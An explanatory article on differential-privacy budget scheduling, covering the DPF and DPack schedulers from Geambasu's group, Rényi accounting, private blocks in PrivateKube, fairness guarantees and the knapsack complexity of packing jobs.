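# Roxana Geambasu's work on scheduling the privacy budget: DPF and DPack

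## The privacy budget as a resource that jobs share

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee for computations on personal data. A computation that meets it mixes random noise into its work, so that the output changes little in probability when one record joins or leaves the data. Some information still leaks, in an amount that the guarantee bounds, and the amounts add up over repeated computations. An organisation that trains many models on the same users can fix an upper limit for the total in advance, the privacy budget, and then has to decide which jobs receive a part of it. (A job here is one training run or one statistic that asks for budget.)

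Roxana Geambasu is an associate professor of computer science at Columbia University who works on security and privacy in software systems. Her 2021 paper, *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, introduced DPF, a scheduler that puts fairness first. She wrote it with Tao Luo, Mingen Pan, Pierre Tholoniat and Asaf Cidon of Columbia and Mathias Lécuyer, then at Microsoft Research. *DPack* (2025) introduced a scheduler of the same name that tries to complete as many jobs as possible. She wrote it with Tholoniat, Cidon and Lécuyer, as well as Kelly Kostopoulou and Junfeng Yang of Columbia and Mosharaf Chowdhury of the University of Michigan.

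### Why many models leak more than one

A company might retrain an auto-complete model on its users' email every week and send each version to their phones. It might use the same email to train a spam filter and an ad-targeting model. An attacker can collect all these models and compare them.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the danger with two statistics: the average salary of everyone in a dataset, and the average salary of everyone except the person with ID 1234. Neither average alone reveals anything about a particular person, but anyone who has both and knows how many people are in the dataset can work out that person's salary. If 100 people earn 50,000 on average, and the 99 without person 1234 earn 49,500 on average, then person 1234 earns 100 × 50,000 − 99 × 49,500 = 99,500.

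The example is artificial, as its authors admit, because the attacker gets exactly the right pair of queries and already knows the ID. But something similar happens with models that a company updates. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Geambasu co-wrote, starts with a simple average published before and after new records are added. An attacker can use the two averages to work out the average of the new records alone, then test whether a given person is among them, even in cases where the updated average by itself would not allow it. The paper also presents attacks that exploit the same effect in trained models.

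DP limits what such comparisons can reveal. A randomised algorithm Q satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

P(Q(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Q(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, about 2.7 times. At ε = 10, the budget Luo and colleagues used in their Amazon reviews experiment, the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak worst-case guarantee. Delta (δ) is a small allowance on top of this limit. People often describe it as the chance that the guarantee fails, but Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that this covers two quite different situations: privacy may weaken gradually, or the secret may be fully revealed with probability δ. The usual advice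 is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The amount of noise needed depends on the computation's sensitivity, the most that one record can change its result. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, a standard deviation of (sensitivity/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) is enough when ε is below 1.

Privacy loss can be budgeted because DP composes. Under basic composition, an (ε₁, δ₁)-DP computation and an (ε₂, δ₂)-DP computation on the same data together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-DP, even if someone designs the second after seeing the output of the first. An organisation can therefore set a total ε for the data, subtract each job's ε from it, and stop running jobs when nothing remains.

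### Rényi DP, with a worked example

Basic composition is safe but wasteful, because it assumes that every job's worst case happens at once. Rényi DP, which Mironov proposed, keeps the accounts differently. Where pure DP (δ = 0) bounds the ratio between the two probabilities for every single output, Rényi DP bounds a kind of average of that ratio, the Rényi divergence:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_{x∼Q}[(P(x)/Q(x))^α].

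P and Q are the distributions of outputs with and without the record, and α, the order, is a number above 1. A high order gives more weight to rare outputs with extreme ratios; at infinite order only the most extreme ratio counts, and the definition becomes pure DP again. At each order the losses of successive jobs simply add. At the end, one formula turns the total back into an ordinary guarantee:

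ε_DP = ε + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The formula is valid at every order, so whoever keeps the accounts may choose the order with the smallest result and ignore the others.

Suppose a dataset has a budget of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷, and a queue of identical jobs each add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 to a result of sensitivity 1. Under basic composition, each job needs its own δ, say 10⁻⁹. The noise formula then gives each job an ε of √(2 ln(1.25 × 10⁹))/10, or about 0.647. Ten divided by 0.647 is about 15.5, so 15 jobs fit. Their δs add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, well below the limit.

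Under Rényi DP, the dataset has a separate capacity at each order α. This capacity is the budget of 10 minus the conversion term, or 10 − ln(10⁷)/(α − 1) ≈ 10 − 16.12/(α − 1). A Gaussian job with sensitivity 1 and standard deviation σ uses α/(2σ²) of it, which here is α/200.

| Order α | Capacity | Cost per job | Jobs that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.94 | 0.015 | 129 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 0.020 | 231 |
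| 5 | 5.97 | 0.025 | 238 |
| 6 | 6.78 | 0.030 | 225 |
| 8 | 7.70 | 0.040 | 192 |
| 16 | 8.93 | 0.080 | 111 |
| 64 | 9.74 | 0.320 | 30 |

Order 5 fits 238 jobs, almost sixteen times as many as basic composition. Converting back gives 238 × 0.025 + 16.12/4 = 9.98, just under 10. The gap widens with the number of jobs because k equal Gaussian jobs are equivalent to one job with its noise divided by k under basic composition, but only by √k under Rényi DP.

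The table also shows that the best order depends on how many jobs share the data, which makes scheduling harder. Among the orders listed, the best for a single job is 64, where it converts to an ε of about 0.58, but the best for a full load is 5. The best order also changes when jobs use other kinds of noise. Nobody can safely choose an order before knowing which jobs will share the data, so both of the group's schedulers track budget use at several orders.

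This conversion is still in use, and *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026) states it in the same form. Tighter but more complicated versions have existed since 2020, as *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) notes, so 238 is, if anything, low.

### Private blocks

The privacy budget for a fixed dataset eventually runs out, but a company keeps collecting data. If every job draws on a single budget for the whole data stream, training has to stop when that budget is used up, even on new records that no job has read.

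*Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform* (Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2019) removed this problem in Sage, an earlier system from Geambasu's group. Sage splits the stream into private blocks, non-overlapping parts such as one day's records, and gives each block its own budget. A job can combine any number of blocks, and it uses budget only from the blocks it reads. It requests this budget with a demand vector, which has one entry per block. For example, a job that requests 0.5 from each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and nothing from Thursday has the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

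Bounding the privacy loss on each block bounds it for the whole stream, because each record sits in exactly one block. A job that never reads that block produces the same distribution of outputs whether or not the record exists, so its output doesn't help an attacker learn about the record. Only jobs that read the block add to the record's privacy loss, so the loss over the entire stream is at most the largest loss on any single block, not the sum over all jobs.

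Lécuyer and colleagues proved this for a fixed dataset and then for a growing one. In the growing case, developers choose later jobs, budgets and blocks based on earlier results, and earlier models influence the new data (a recommender changes what people click on next). Sage retires a block when its budget is used up, and new blocks arrive with a full budget. Training can therefore continue indefinitely if new data arrives fast enough for the number of jobs.

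Running a job separately on each block and averaging the results can take more data than running it once on the combined blocks, because each block needs fresh noise. In Sage's tests on New York taxi rides, checking that a linear model met its quality target took ten times as much data with separate blocks of 500,000 rides, and almost a hundred times as much with blocks of 100,000.

What counts as one record is a choice, and how much of a person's behaviour stays hidden depends on it. Sage mostly protected single events. Luo and colleagues extended the blocks to cover three units of protection:

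- Event DP hides one data point, such as a click. The blocks are periods of time. A user who clicks on pages about the same illness fifty times gets little cover from it, because the pattern can survive the loss of any one click.
- User-time DP hides everything that one user did in one period, such as a day. The blocks are combinations of user and period, so the next day's data comes with a fresh budget.
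- User DP hides everything a user ever contributes. The blocks are users, or groups of users, and new data from an existing user goes into a block whose budget may already be gone.

User DP is the hardest to sustain, since only new users bring new budget. The number of users is itself private, so the system keeps a noisy count of them, which uses a little of every block's budget. Jobs request users only up to a cautious lower estimate, to avoid spending budget on users who do not exist.

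Stronger protection also lowers accuracy. Luo and colleagues trained a small recurrent neural network to sort Amazon reviews by product category. With 20 million reviews and ε = 0.5, it reached 72% accuracy under event DP, 70% under user-time DP and 68% under user DP, compared with 77% for a model trained without privacy protection. With 2.5 million reviews and the same ε, it reached 68% under event DP and 57% under user DP. A team that wants user-level protection will tend to ask for more budget, more blocks, or both.

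### One job's path through PrivateKube

The group implemented these ideas in PrivateKube, which extends Kubernetes, a widely used program that assigns software to the machines of a cluster. Kubernetes matches pods (packaged software that needs processors and memory) to nodes (the machines that have them). PrivateKube also matches privacy claims, which request budget, to private blocks, which hold it.

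The review classifier's programmer writes each step to satisfy DP and assigns a quarter of the job's ε to preparing the text, half to training and a quarter to evaluation. When the job starts, it creates a privacy claim that specifies its demand vector and the blocks it needs, usually as a range of dates. It then calls the allocate function. PrivateKube checks that every requested block still has enough budget to meet the demand in principle, and puts the claim in the scheduler's queue. The step that downloads the data starts only if the scheduler grants the claim, after which the job reads the blocks, trains the model and evaluates it.

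Nothing has left the system yet. Before uploading the model, the job calls consume, which permanently deducts the budget from the blocks. The upload runs only if that call succeeds. A job that stops early can call release to return any budget it has reserved but not consumed, and PrivateKube can do the same for a job that crashes. The system therefore tracks the consumed, reserved and remaining budget for each block. The prototype also displays budget use alongside processor and memory use in Grafana, a common monitoring tool. The group needed about 150 lines of code to add this display.

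Luo and colleagues assume that programmers inside the organisation implement DP correctly and follow the protocol, and that the computing infrastructure works as it should. They do not trust whoever receives the models, whether on a phone, in another team's model store or through a public interface. Tholoniat and colleagues make the same assumptions. PrivateKube therefore tracks the budget but does not check that jobs add enough noise. If a bug makes a job add too little, the model leaks more than its allocated budget allows, and PrivateKube's records will not show it. However, programmers may ask for more budget than they need, because a larger budget makes a model more accurate, so Luo and colleagues want a scheduler that gives them a reason to share.

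### How privacy differs from processor time

Researchers have studied schedulers for processors and memory for decades, but two properties of the privacy budget make it hard to reuse one here.

Once a model is released, the privacy budget used to train it is permanently gone from the data blocks it was trained on. A processor core that serves one job this minute can serve another the next, so a scheduler can later correct a poor choice about cores, but not one about privacy budget. If a scheduler gives all the budget to the jobs now waiting, none is left for a job that arrives tomorrow and needs the same days of data.

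PrivateKube also serves jobs all-or-nothing, so a job gets either its whole demand from every block it asked for or no budget at all. Its designers give several reasons for this choice. Programmers tune settings such as the learning rate and batch size for a particular ε, and a model trained with a smaller one may behave in ways that are hard to predict. Some teams need to train models with equal budgets so that they can compare them. Others search for a sufficient budget on a fixed schedule, as Sage did. Budget is also irreplaceable, so it makes sense never to grant a job more than it asked for.

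Luo and colleagues call the all-or-nothing rule "a plausible assumption, though not the only reasonable one", and their accuracy figures support that caution. With 20 million reviews under event DP, cutting ε from 5 to 0.5 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 72%, so a job could have received a tenth of the budget it requested and lost little accuracy. With 2.5 million reviews under user DP, the same cut lowered accuracy from 68% to 57%, below the 60% goal they had set for the model, so a partial grant would have been wasted. Accuracy changes gradually in both cases. The all-or-nothing step comes from the target someone sets for the model, so how well the rule fits depends on how firm that target is.

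## DPF: sharing the budget fairly

A team that asks for a larger ε gets a more accurate model but leaves less budget for other teams. When Luo and colleagues gave their review classifier ten times the budget, its accuracy on 2.5 million reviews under event DP rose by only three percentage points. Under basic composition, the extra budget could have supported nine more jobs of the original size.

Users of shared computer clusters do respond to incentives like this. In *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a set of slides on cluster scheduling, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues describe two real cases. A cloud provider had separate quotas for two kinds of task, "map" and "reduce", and users who found the map quota too low ran their map tasks in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough (for example, 80% of the time), so users ran empty loops to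 raise their usage.

A scheduler that aims only for high utilisation can even reward lying. In another example from the slides, two users share 100 processors and 100 GB of memory, and every task needs one processor and 2 GB. If one user claims to need two processors per task, her tasks seem to make fuller use of the cluster, and the scheduler favours them. The case for putting fairness first is that a scheduler's decisions rest on the demands teams report, so a rule that rewards inflated demands will share out the budget efficiently among false requests.

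### Dominant Resource Fairness and why it fails here

The standard way to share a single resource fairly is max-min fairness. Every user can claim an equal share, and whatever some users leave unclaimed goes to those who want more. Users gain nothing by asking for more than they need. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (DRF; Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended this idea to several resources. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction they take of any resource, and DRF equalises these shares across users.

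Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. One user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 GB, so her dominant resource is memory, and each task uses 2/9 of it. The other user's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 GB, so his dominant resource is processors, and each task uses 1/3 of them. DRF runs three of her tasks and two of his, which gives each user a dominant share of 2/3. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) still describes DRF as the most widely adopted baseline for sharing several resources.

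Luo and colleagues treat each private block as a separate resource. DRF is designed to share multiple resources, but it divides everything available among the users who are present, while jobs and blocks keep arriving. Spent privacy budget never returns, so there may be none left for a later job, even one that needs no more than a fair share. *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance* (2014) had already criticised fair-division theory for ignoring the arrival and completion of jobs.

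DRF also hands out resources in proportion to demand, which wastes budget when jobs are all-or-nothing. If two jobs each need 0.6 of a block, DRF gives each half the block and neither can run. Giving one job its full 0.6 would let it run without hurting the other.

Earlier work had solved parts of the problem. *No Agent Left Behind* (Kash, Procaccia and Shah, 2014) studies users who arrive one at a time and receive resources that cannot be taken back. Its mechanism, Dynamic DRF, requires the number of users, n, in advance. To protect later users, it allocates at most k/n of any resource by the time the k-th user has arrived, but it assumes that users can benefit from any fraction of a task. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) covers tasks that are useful only with a full bundle of resources. Its mechanism, SequentialMinMax, allocates only complete bundles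 but reserves nothing for later users. DPF (Dominant Private block Fairness) combines gradual release with all-or-nothing allocation.

### How DPF works

The operator chooses a number N, and each block's fair share is its budget divided by N. With a budget of 10 and N = 100, for example, the fair share is 0.1. DPF then works as follows:

1. A new block starts with its whole budget locked.
2. Each arriving job unlocks one fair share in every block it requests, until the block is fully unlocked.
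3. DPF sorts the waiting jobs by dominant share, the largest fraction of any one block's budget that the job requests. The smallest goes first. If two jobs tie, DPF compares their second-largest shares, then their third-largest, and so on.
4. DPF goes down the list. If every block a job requests has enough unlocked budget, the job gets its whole demand. Otherwise DPF skips it and tries the next one.

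Skipped jobs stay in the queue, but DPF does not save up budget for them. A large job can therefore wait while smaller ones that arrived later overtake it.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with three jobs and two blocks, where the fair share of each block is 1. Job 1 demands (0.5, 1.5) from the two blocks, job 2 demands (1.0, 1.0) and job 3 demands (1.5, 1.0). Both blocks have the same total budget, so ranking jobs by their largest demand gives the same order as ranking them by dominant share.

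| Arrival | Unlocked and unspent | Order | Result | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1 | Job 1 waits | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Job 2 | (2.0, 2.0) | 2, 1 | Job 2 runs, job 1 waits | (1.0, 1.0) |
| Job 3 | (2.0, 2.0) | 1, 3 | Job 1 runs, job 3 waits | (1.5, 0.5) |

Job 1 has to wait at first because it needs 1.5 from block 2, which has only 1.0 available. Job 2 needs exactly its fair share and runs on arrival. When job 3 arrives, its largest demand ties with job 1's at 1.5, so DPF compares their second-largest demands: 0.5 for job 1 and 1.0 for job 3. (The paper's text misprints the 1.0 as 1.5 and attributes it to job 2, but the order is the same.) Job 1 therefore runs first and leaves 0.5 in block 2, which is too little for job 3. If N is 3, both blocks are now fully unlocked and job 3 can never run. With a larger N, the next job to request block 2 unlocks another 1.0, and job 3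 may then run.

### Four guarantees and their conditions

Luo and colleagues prove four properties of DPF, using definitions that they adapted from Kash and colleagues.

Under the *sharing incentive*, DPF immediately grants any job that is among the first N to request each of its blocks and asks for no more than the fair share of any of them. The job's arrival unlocks at least as much budget as it needs. Waiting jobs that asked for more than a fair share have larger dominant shares, so they rank behind it and can't take that budget first. A late job with a small demand may rank ahead, but if it is still waiting, one of its blocks has too little budget left, and the new job's arrival can't unlock any more of that block. Jobs that come after the first N, or ask for more than a fair share, get only what is left over. The operator chooses N, and that choice affects which jobs have the guarantee.

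*Strategy-proofness* means that a job cannot gain by misreporting its demand. A job that asks for too little doesn't get the budget it needs, and asking for too much can only push it down the list. The proof also assumes that the extra budget is worthless to the job, which fits poorly with the reason for wanting strategy-proofness, namely that teams gain accuracy from extra budget. If accuracy rises gradually with budget, only the risk of a longer wait discourages a team from asking for too much, and requests below the fair share don't carry that risk. Under the sharing incentive, a job among the first N that needs half its fair share can ask for all of it and still run at once.

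*Dynamic envy-freeness* means that a waiting job would gain nothing from the allocation of any job that DPF granted after the waiting job joined the queue, unless the two have identical dominant shares. If the granted job has a smaller dominant share, its allocation is less than the waiting job needs in at least one block. If it has a larger dominant share, DPF must have skipped the waiting job because some block had too little budget left, so the granted job's allocation from that block would also be too small for the waiting job. A job may still envy one that DPF granted before it arrived.

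This exception is hard to avoid. Kash and colleagues proved that with three or more users and two or more resources, no mechanism can rule out all envy and also use the budget efficiently at every step. Suppose two of three users have arrived, and each mainly wants a different resource and a ninth as much of the other. Efficiency requires the mechanism to use two thirds of some resource at this point, so it must give at least one of them 3/5 or more of the resource that user mainly wants. If the third user has the same needs as that user, at most 2/5 of the resource is left.

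*Pareto efficiency* means that no other allocation of the unlocked budget could help one job without hurting another. DPF achieves this because it stops only when no other job on the list fits, and each granted job holds exactly the budget it needs, so taking any away would make the job useless. The guarantee does not cover locked budget, which can sit idle if too few jobs request a block. A Pareto-efficient allocation can also run very few jobs. For example, it could give a whole block to one job even if ten smaller jobs could have shared it.

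All four properties also depend on privacy budget being the scarce resource. PrivateKube allocates budget first and leaves processors and memory to the ordinary Kubernetes scheduler. Luo and colleagues leave open how to schedule privacy budget and computing resources together with the same guarantees.

### Could a team gain by submitting many jobs?

The strategy-proofness theorem covers one job that misreports its own demand. Luo and colleagues do not analyse a team that submits several jobs, but judging from how the algorithm works, such a team could probably gain in at least two ways.

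A team could submit dummy jobs to unlock budget. In the worked example, job 1 waits because block 2 has only 1.0 unlocked. If its team adds a dummy job with a demand of 0.01 from each block, the dummy unlocks another 1.0 in both, and job 1 runs before job 2 arrives. The dummy also takes up one of the N guaranteed places on each block, leaving one fewer for later jobs.

The team could also split a large job into small ones. DPF ranks each job separately and keeps no running total for a team, so a team can get ten fair shares by submitting ten small jobs. With Gaussian noise and Rényi accounting, splitting a statistic doesn't reduce its accuracy. A team that wants an average with noise of standard deviation σ can run it k times with noise σ√k and average the results. The final noise is σ and the total privacy loss is the same, but each piece has only 1/k of the original dominant share. However,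 DPF may grant only some of the pieces, which would leave a noisier result.

A theorem by Parkes and colleagues suggests that this is hard to fix by changing the ranking rule alone. When users want many indivisible bundles, no mechanism can combine strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive. DPF avoids this result by treating every job as a separate user who wants exactly one bundle. The system relies on programmers to follow its protocol, and a cap on each team's jobs would limit both tricks, but the proof includes neither safeguard.

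### Unlocking by time and Rényi accounting

A second version of DPF unlocks budget over time instead of with arrivals. Many organisations delete data after a fixed period, and this version spreads each block's budget evenly over that period. If the data is kept for a year, a third of the budget is unlocked after four months. The pace is predictable, and budget keeps unlocking until the data is deleted.

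The sharing incentive no longer holds, because an arriving job does not unlock its own fair share. A stream of smaller jobs can take each new portion of budget first, so a job with a modest demand may wait a long time or never run. The other three properties still hold.

DPF also has a Rényi version, in which each block has a separate budget at every order. A job's dominant share is the largest fraction of the budget it requests from any block at any order. To grant the job, DPF needs enough unlocked budget at only one order in each block, and that order can differ between blocks. It then deducts the job's demand at every order, even if this makes some balances negative. The overall guarantee still holds because each block always keeps at least one order within its limit, and one is enough to convert back to ordinary DP. Requiring enough budget at all orders would lose most of the benefit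 of Rényi accounting.

Ranking by the worst order can make a job look much larger than it is. The Gaussian job from the earlier worked example, with noise of 10 and a block budget of ε = 10, uses about 0.43% of the block's capacity at order 4 but 3.3% at order 64, and DPF ranks it by the larger figure. The four theorems still hold, but a job now counts as modest only if it stays within the fair share at every order, so this one would qualify only if N were 30 or less.

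### The 2021 experiments

Luo and colleagues compared DPF with two simple rules. First-come-first-served grants budget to jobs in order of arrival, with all the budget available from the start. Round robin divides unlocked budget evenly among the waiting jobs. The experiments measured how many jobs ran and how long they waited, but not how evenly budget was spread among teams.

The simplest test had a single block and an average of one job arriving per second. Three quarters of the jobs requested 1% of the budget and the rest requested 10%. DPF granted up to 100 jobs, the most that could fit. Round robin granted at most 38, and only 20 at high N, because it left budget in jobs that had received only part of their request. First-come-first-served granted 28, since early large jobs used up most of the block. With one block, a job's dominant share is its size, so DPF serves the smallest job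 first. When all jobs were the same size, DPF granted no more than first-come-first-served and was slightly slower.

Judging by average demand, an N high enough to reliably shut out large jobs also removes the fair-share guarantee for small ones. Small jobs make up three quarters of arrivals and request 1% of the block each, an average of 0.75% per arrival. Each arrival unlocks 1/N of the budget, so once N exceeds about 133, small jobs can use all the budget as it unlocks, and large ones get nothing. But a small job's 1% demand is within the fair share only if N is 100 or less. At N = 175, where only small jobs ran, the fair share was about 0.57%, less than the 1% each requested. The paper's text reverses this comparison. The sharing incentive therefore covered none of the small jobs, and some had to wait.

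A harder test added a new block every ten seconds. A quarter of the jobs requested the last ten blocks and the rest requested only the newest, and total demand was 13.5 times the supply. Even at N above 400, DPF granted about twice as many jobs as first-come-first-served. Its count fell at very high N because some blocks never received enough requests to unlock fully. Unlocking by time avoided that problem and did much better at very high N.

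Switching to Rényi accounting made a larger difference than any choice of scheduler. With Rényi accounting, DPF at its best setting granted over 17 times as many jobs as it did with basic composition, and even first-come-first-served clearly beat DPF without it. Luo and colleagues had to raise the arrival rate from 12.8 to 234.4 jobs per second to reach these numbers.

They also built a more realistic workload, with 14 types of job, from 43.4 million Amazon reviews by 3.7 million users. Six types computed statistics, such as the number of reviews or the average rating, with an ε between 0.01 and 0.1. The other eight trained models that classified reviews by product category or by whether they were positive, with an ε between 0.5 and 5. The models ranged from a linear model with 101 parameters to a version of the language model BERT with about 860,000 trainable parameters. Each job requested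 the fewest blocks it needed to reach a set accuracy, and requests ranged from 1 to 500 blocks. Statistics made up 75% of the jobs. The experiment replayed 50 days of data with 300 jobs arriving per day, for a total of about 15,000.

| Unit of protection | Jobs granted by DPF | Share of arrivals | Gain over first-come-first-served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 13,800 | 92% | 67% |
| User-time | 10,400 | 69% | 75% |
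| User | 6,700 | 45% | 17% |

These figures use Rényi accounting. Stronger protection lowers the number of grants because each job then needs more of the privacy budget. Luo and colleagues do not explain why the gain under user DP is so much smaller.

On this workload, Rényi accounting added only about 29% to the number of grants under event DP. Part of the reason is that basic composition must already have granted roughly 10,700 of the 15,000 jobs, so granting every job would have been a gain of only about 40%. The kinds of jobs that ran changed more than the number did. With a job's size defined as its ε multiplied by its number of blocks, basic composition granted only jobs below 0.1, all of them statistics, while Rényi accounting granted every job below 2 and some as large as 10, including models.

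DPF granted more jobs, but some had to wait for budget to unlock, whereas first-come-first-served grants a job on arrival or not at all. Luo and colleagues call the delay on the Amazon workload reasonable, but their text describes the measurements as user DP and the caption labels them event DP, so it is unclear which they mean.

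## DPack: fitting in as many jobs as possible

Spent privacy budget never returns, so a job shut out by poor packing can never run on that data, however small or valuable it is. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore argue that a privacy scheduler should complete as many jobs as possible. If some jobs matter more than others, the organisation can assign weights, and the scheduler then maximises the total weight of completed jobs. The researchers also point out that jobs after the first N on a block have no fair-share guarantee, so pursuing this aim doesn't take one away from them.

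Fitting more jobs under the original privacy limit also gives organisations less reason to exceed it. *Cohere* (Küchler, Opel and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a rival system, notes that organisations often avoid running out by periodically refreshing their users' budgets, which undermines the privacy guarantee.

### Packing several blocks at once

In the classic knapsack problem, someone has a bag of limited capacity and wants to fill it with the most valuable selection of items. With several private blocks, the bag has several capacities, and a selection must respect all of them. This is the multidimensional knapsack problem. For jobs i with weights wᵢ, blocks j with remaining budgets cⱼ, and demands dᵢⱼ, the scheduler chooses xᵢ = 1 (grant) or xᵢ = 0 (refuse) for each job to

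maximise Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, subject to Σᵢ dᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ cⱼ for every block j.

If all weights are 1, the sum is simply the number of jobs granted.

DPF amounts to a greedy method for this problem. It ranks the jobs by a score and grants each one that still fits. With weights included, a job's score is wᵢ divided by its dominant share, maxⱼ(dᵢⱼ/cⱼ). The maximum doesn't account for how many blocks a job uses, so DPF can pack jobs very badly.

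Suppose three blocks each have a budget of 1, all of it unlocked. Job 1 needs 0.6 from every block. Jobs 2, 3 and 4 each need 0.7 from a different block. DPF grants job 1 first because it has the smallest dominant share. That leaves 0.4 in each block, which is too little for any of the other jobs. If the scheduler instead grants the job with the smallest total demand first, jobs 2, 3 and 4 all run, because each needs 0.7 in total and job 1 needs 1.8. The gap between the two rules grows without limit as blocks and single-block jobs are added in the same pattern. With 100 of each, DPF runs one job and the other rule runs 100.

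DPack's score for ordinary DP accounting follows this idea and replaces the maximum with a sum: wᵢ / Σⱼ(dᵢⱼ/cⱼ). Dividing each demand dᵢⱼ by the block's remaining budget cⱼ makes the demand count for more where budget is scarce. The change helps only when jobs differ, because the two scores rank jobs identically if every job asks for the same amount from the same number of equally full blocks.

Ranking jobs by total demand is a better rule of thumb than ranking them by maximum demand, but it can still pack jobs badly. Suppose one job needs 0.05 of the budget of each of ten blocks, and ten other jobs each need the entire budget of a different one of those blocks. The first job has a total demand of 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it runs first and leaves too little budget for any of them.

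### The privacy knapsack

Rényi accounting changes the problem itself, because a block has to stay within its capacity at only one order α. Tholoniat and colleagues call the result the privacy knapsack. Its objective is the same, but the constraint becomes:

for every block j, there is at least one order α with Σᵢ dᵢⱼα xᵢ ≤ cⱼα.

DPF still ranks each job by its worst order, even if that order turns out not to matter. The block from the earlier worked example, with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁷, shows how much this can cost. Suppose 250 jobs add Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 to a result of sensitivity 1, and another 250 add Laplace noise (a more sharply peaked kind) of scale 5. All have equal weight. Each job uses the following share of the block's capacity:

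| Noise | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.8% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Laplace | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

If the scheduler tracks the eight orders from 3 to 64 that Tholoniat and colleagues used in their controlled tests, a Laplace job uses at most 2.8% of the budget at any order, and a Gaussian job at most 3.3%. DPF therefore serves the Laplace jobs first. It grants 70 of them and then has room for three Gaussian jobs, 73 in total. At order 5, however, a Gaussian job uses less than a third as much budget as a Laplace job, and 238 Gaussian jobs would fit. Comparing the ε of individual jobs would also wrongly favor the Laplace jobs, because one Laplace job satisfies DP with ε = 0.2, while one Gaussian job converts to about 0.58.

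### How DPack works

DPack tries to find the order that will matter for each block before it ranks the jobs:

1. For each block, it considers only the jobs that request that block and ignores their demands elsewhere. At every order, it solves a small knapsack problem approximately to see how much total weight would fit. The order with the highest total is the block's best order.
2. It scores each job by dividing the job's weight by its summed demand. Each demand in the sum is a fraction of the block's remaining capacity at that block's best order.
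3. It goes down the list from the highest score. If every requested block would stay within its capacity at one order or more, the job gets its whole demand. Otherwise DPack skips it.

In the example above, the first step selects order 5, so the Gaussian jobs rank first and DPack grants 238 of them. DPack uses the best order only to rank jobs. When it decides whether a job fits, it accepts any order that still has room.

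The first step considers each block separately, so DPack solves many small problems instead of one large one. This is an approximation, because the step may count a job towards one block's total even though another block has no room for that job.

This version assumes that all jobs and blocks are known in advance. In practice they keep arriving, so DPack runs at regular intervals. Like the time-based version of DPF, it unlocks 1/N of each block's budget per interval. It applies the three steps to the budget that is unlocked and unspent. Jobs that don't fit stay in the queue until they reach the time limit their users set, and unused budget carries over.

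Gradual unlocking delays large jobs. With daily runs and N = 50, a job that needs 30% of a new block under basic composition must wait at least 15 days.

The overall (ε, δ) guarantee is the same as DPF's, because each block still stays within its limit at one order or more.

### What an efficient algorithm can guarantee

Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the privacy knapsack is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every case exactly in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their short proof uses a special case in which each job has the same demand at every order. The orders then make no difference, so a privacy knapsack with one block is an ordinary knapsack, which is already known to be NP-hard.

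With one block, an algorithm can still approximate the optimum to within any error the operator chooses, in time polynomial in the number of jobs and in one divided by the error. It solves an ordinary knapsack approximately at each order and keeps the best result. With two or more blocks, no algorithm can guarantee this accuracy in this running time unless P = NP.

*Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximating Vector Knapsack* (Bringmann, Kulik and Węgrzycki, 2026) describes a construction that shows why a second block makes such a difference. Suppose every job needs roughly a third of each of two blocks, and a job that needs slightly more than a third of block 1 needs exactly that much less than a third of block 2. Three jobs fit only if their deviations from a third of block 1 add up to zero, because a positive total overfills block 1 and a negative total overfills block 2. If each job instead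 needs roughly 1/k of each block, deciding whether k jobs fit means finding k numbers that add up to zero, which is NP-hard when k can be large. An algorithm with an error below 1/k would have to distinguish cases where k jobs fit from cases where only k − 1 do, so it would solve that problem.

Polynomial-time methods exist for any fixed number of blocks and any fixed error, so Tholoniat and colleagues go too far when they conclude that "a similar multi-block efficiency guarantee cannot be formulated" for any polynomial-time algorithm. For two blocks under ordinary accounting, Bringmann and colleagues give a fast algorithm that guarantees almost two thirds of the optimum. With 12 Rényi orders, a scheduler could run it for all 144 pairs of orders and keep the best result.

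Such methods quickly become too slow. For seven blocks and an error of 10%, the running time of Bringmann and colleagues' improved general algorithm grows roughly with the 30th power of the number of jobs, and accounting for Rényi orders multiplies that time further. A practical scheduler for many blocks therefore needs a shortcut like DPack's.

### A flaw in the one-block guarantee

Tholoniat and colleagues also claim a guarantee for DPack itself when there is only one block. They call it a (½ + η)-approximation, where η is a small error that the operator chooses. Their proof assumes that granting jobs in order of weight divided by demand always achieves at least half the optimum. Checking that assumption against standard results on the knapsack problem shows that it is false when weights differ. (This objection comes from that check, not from a published critique.)

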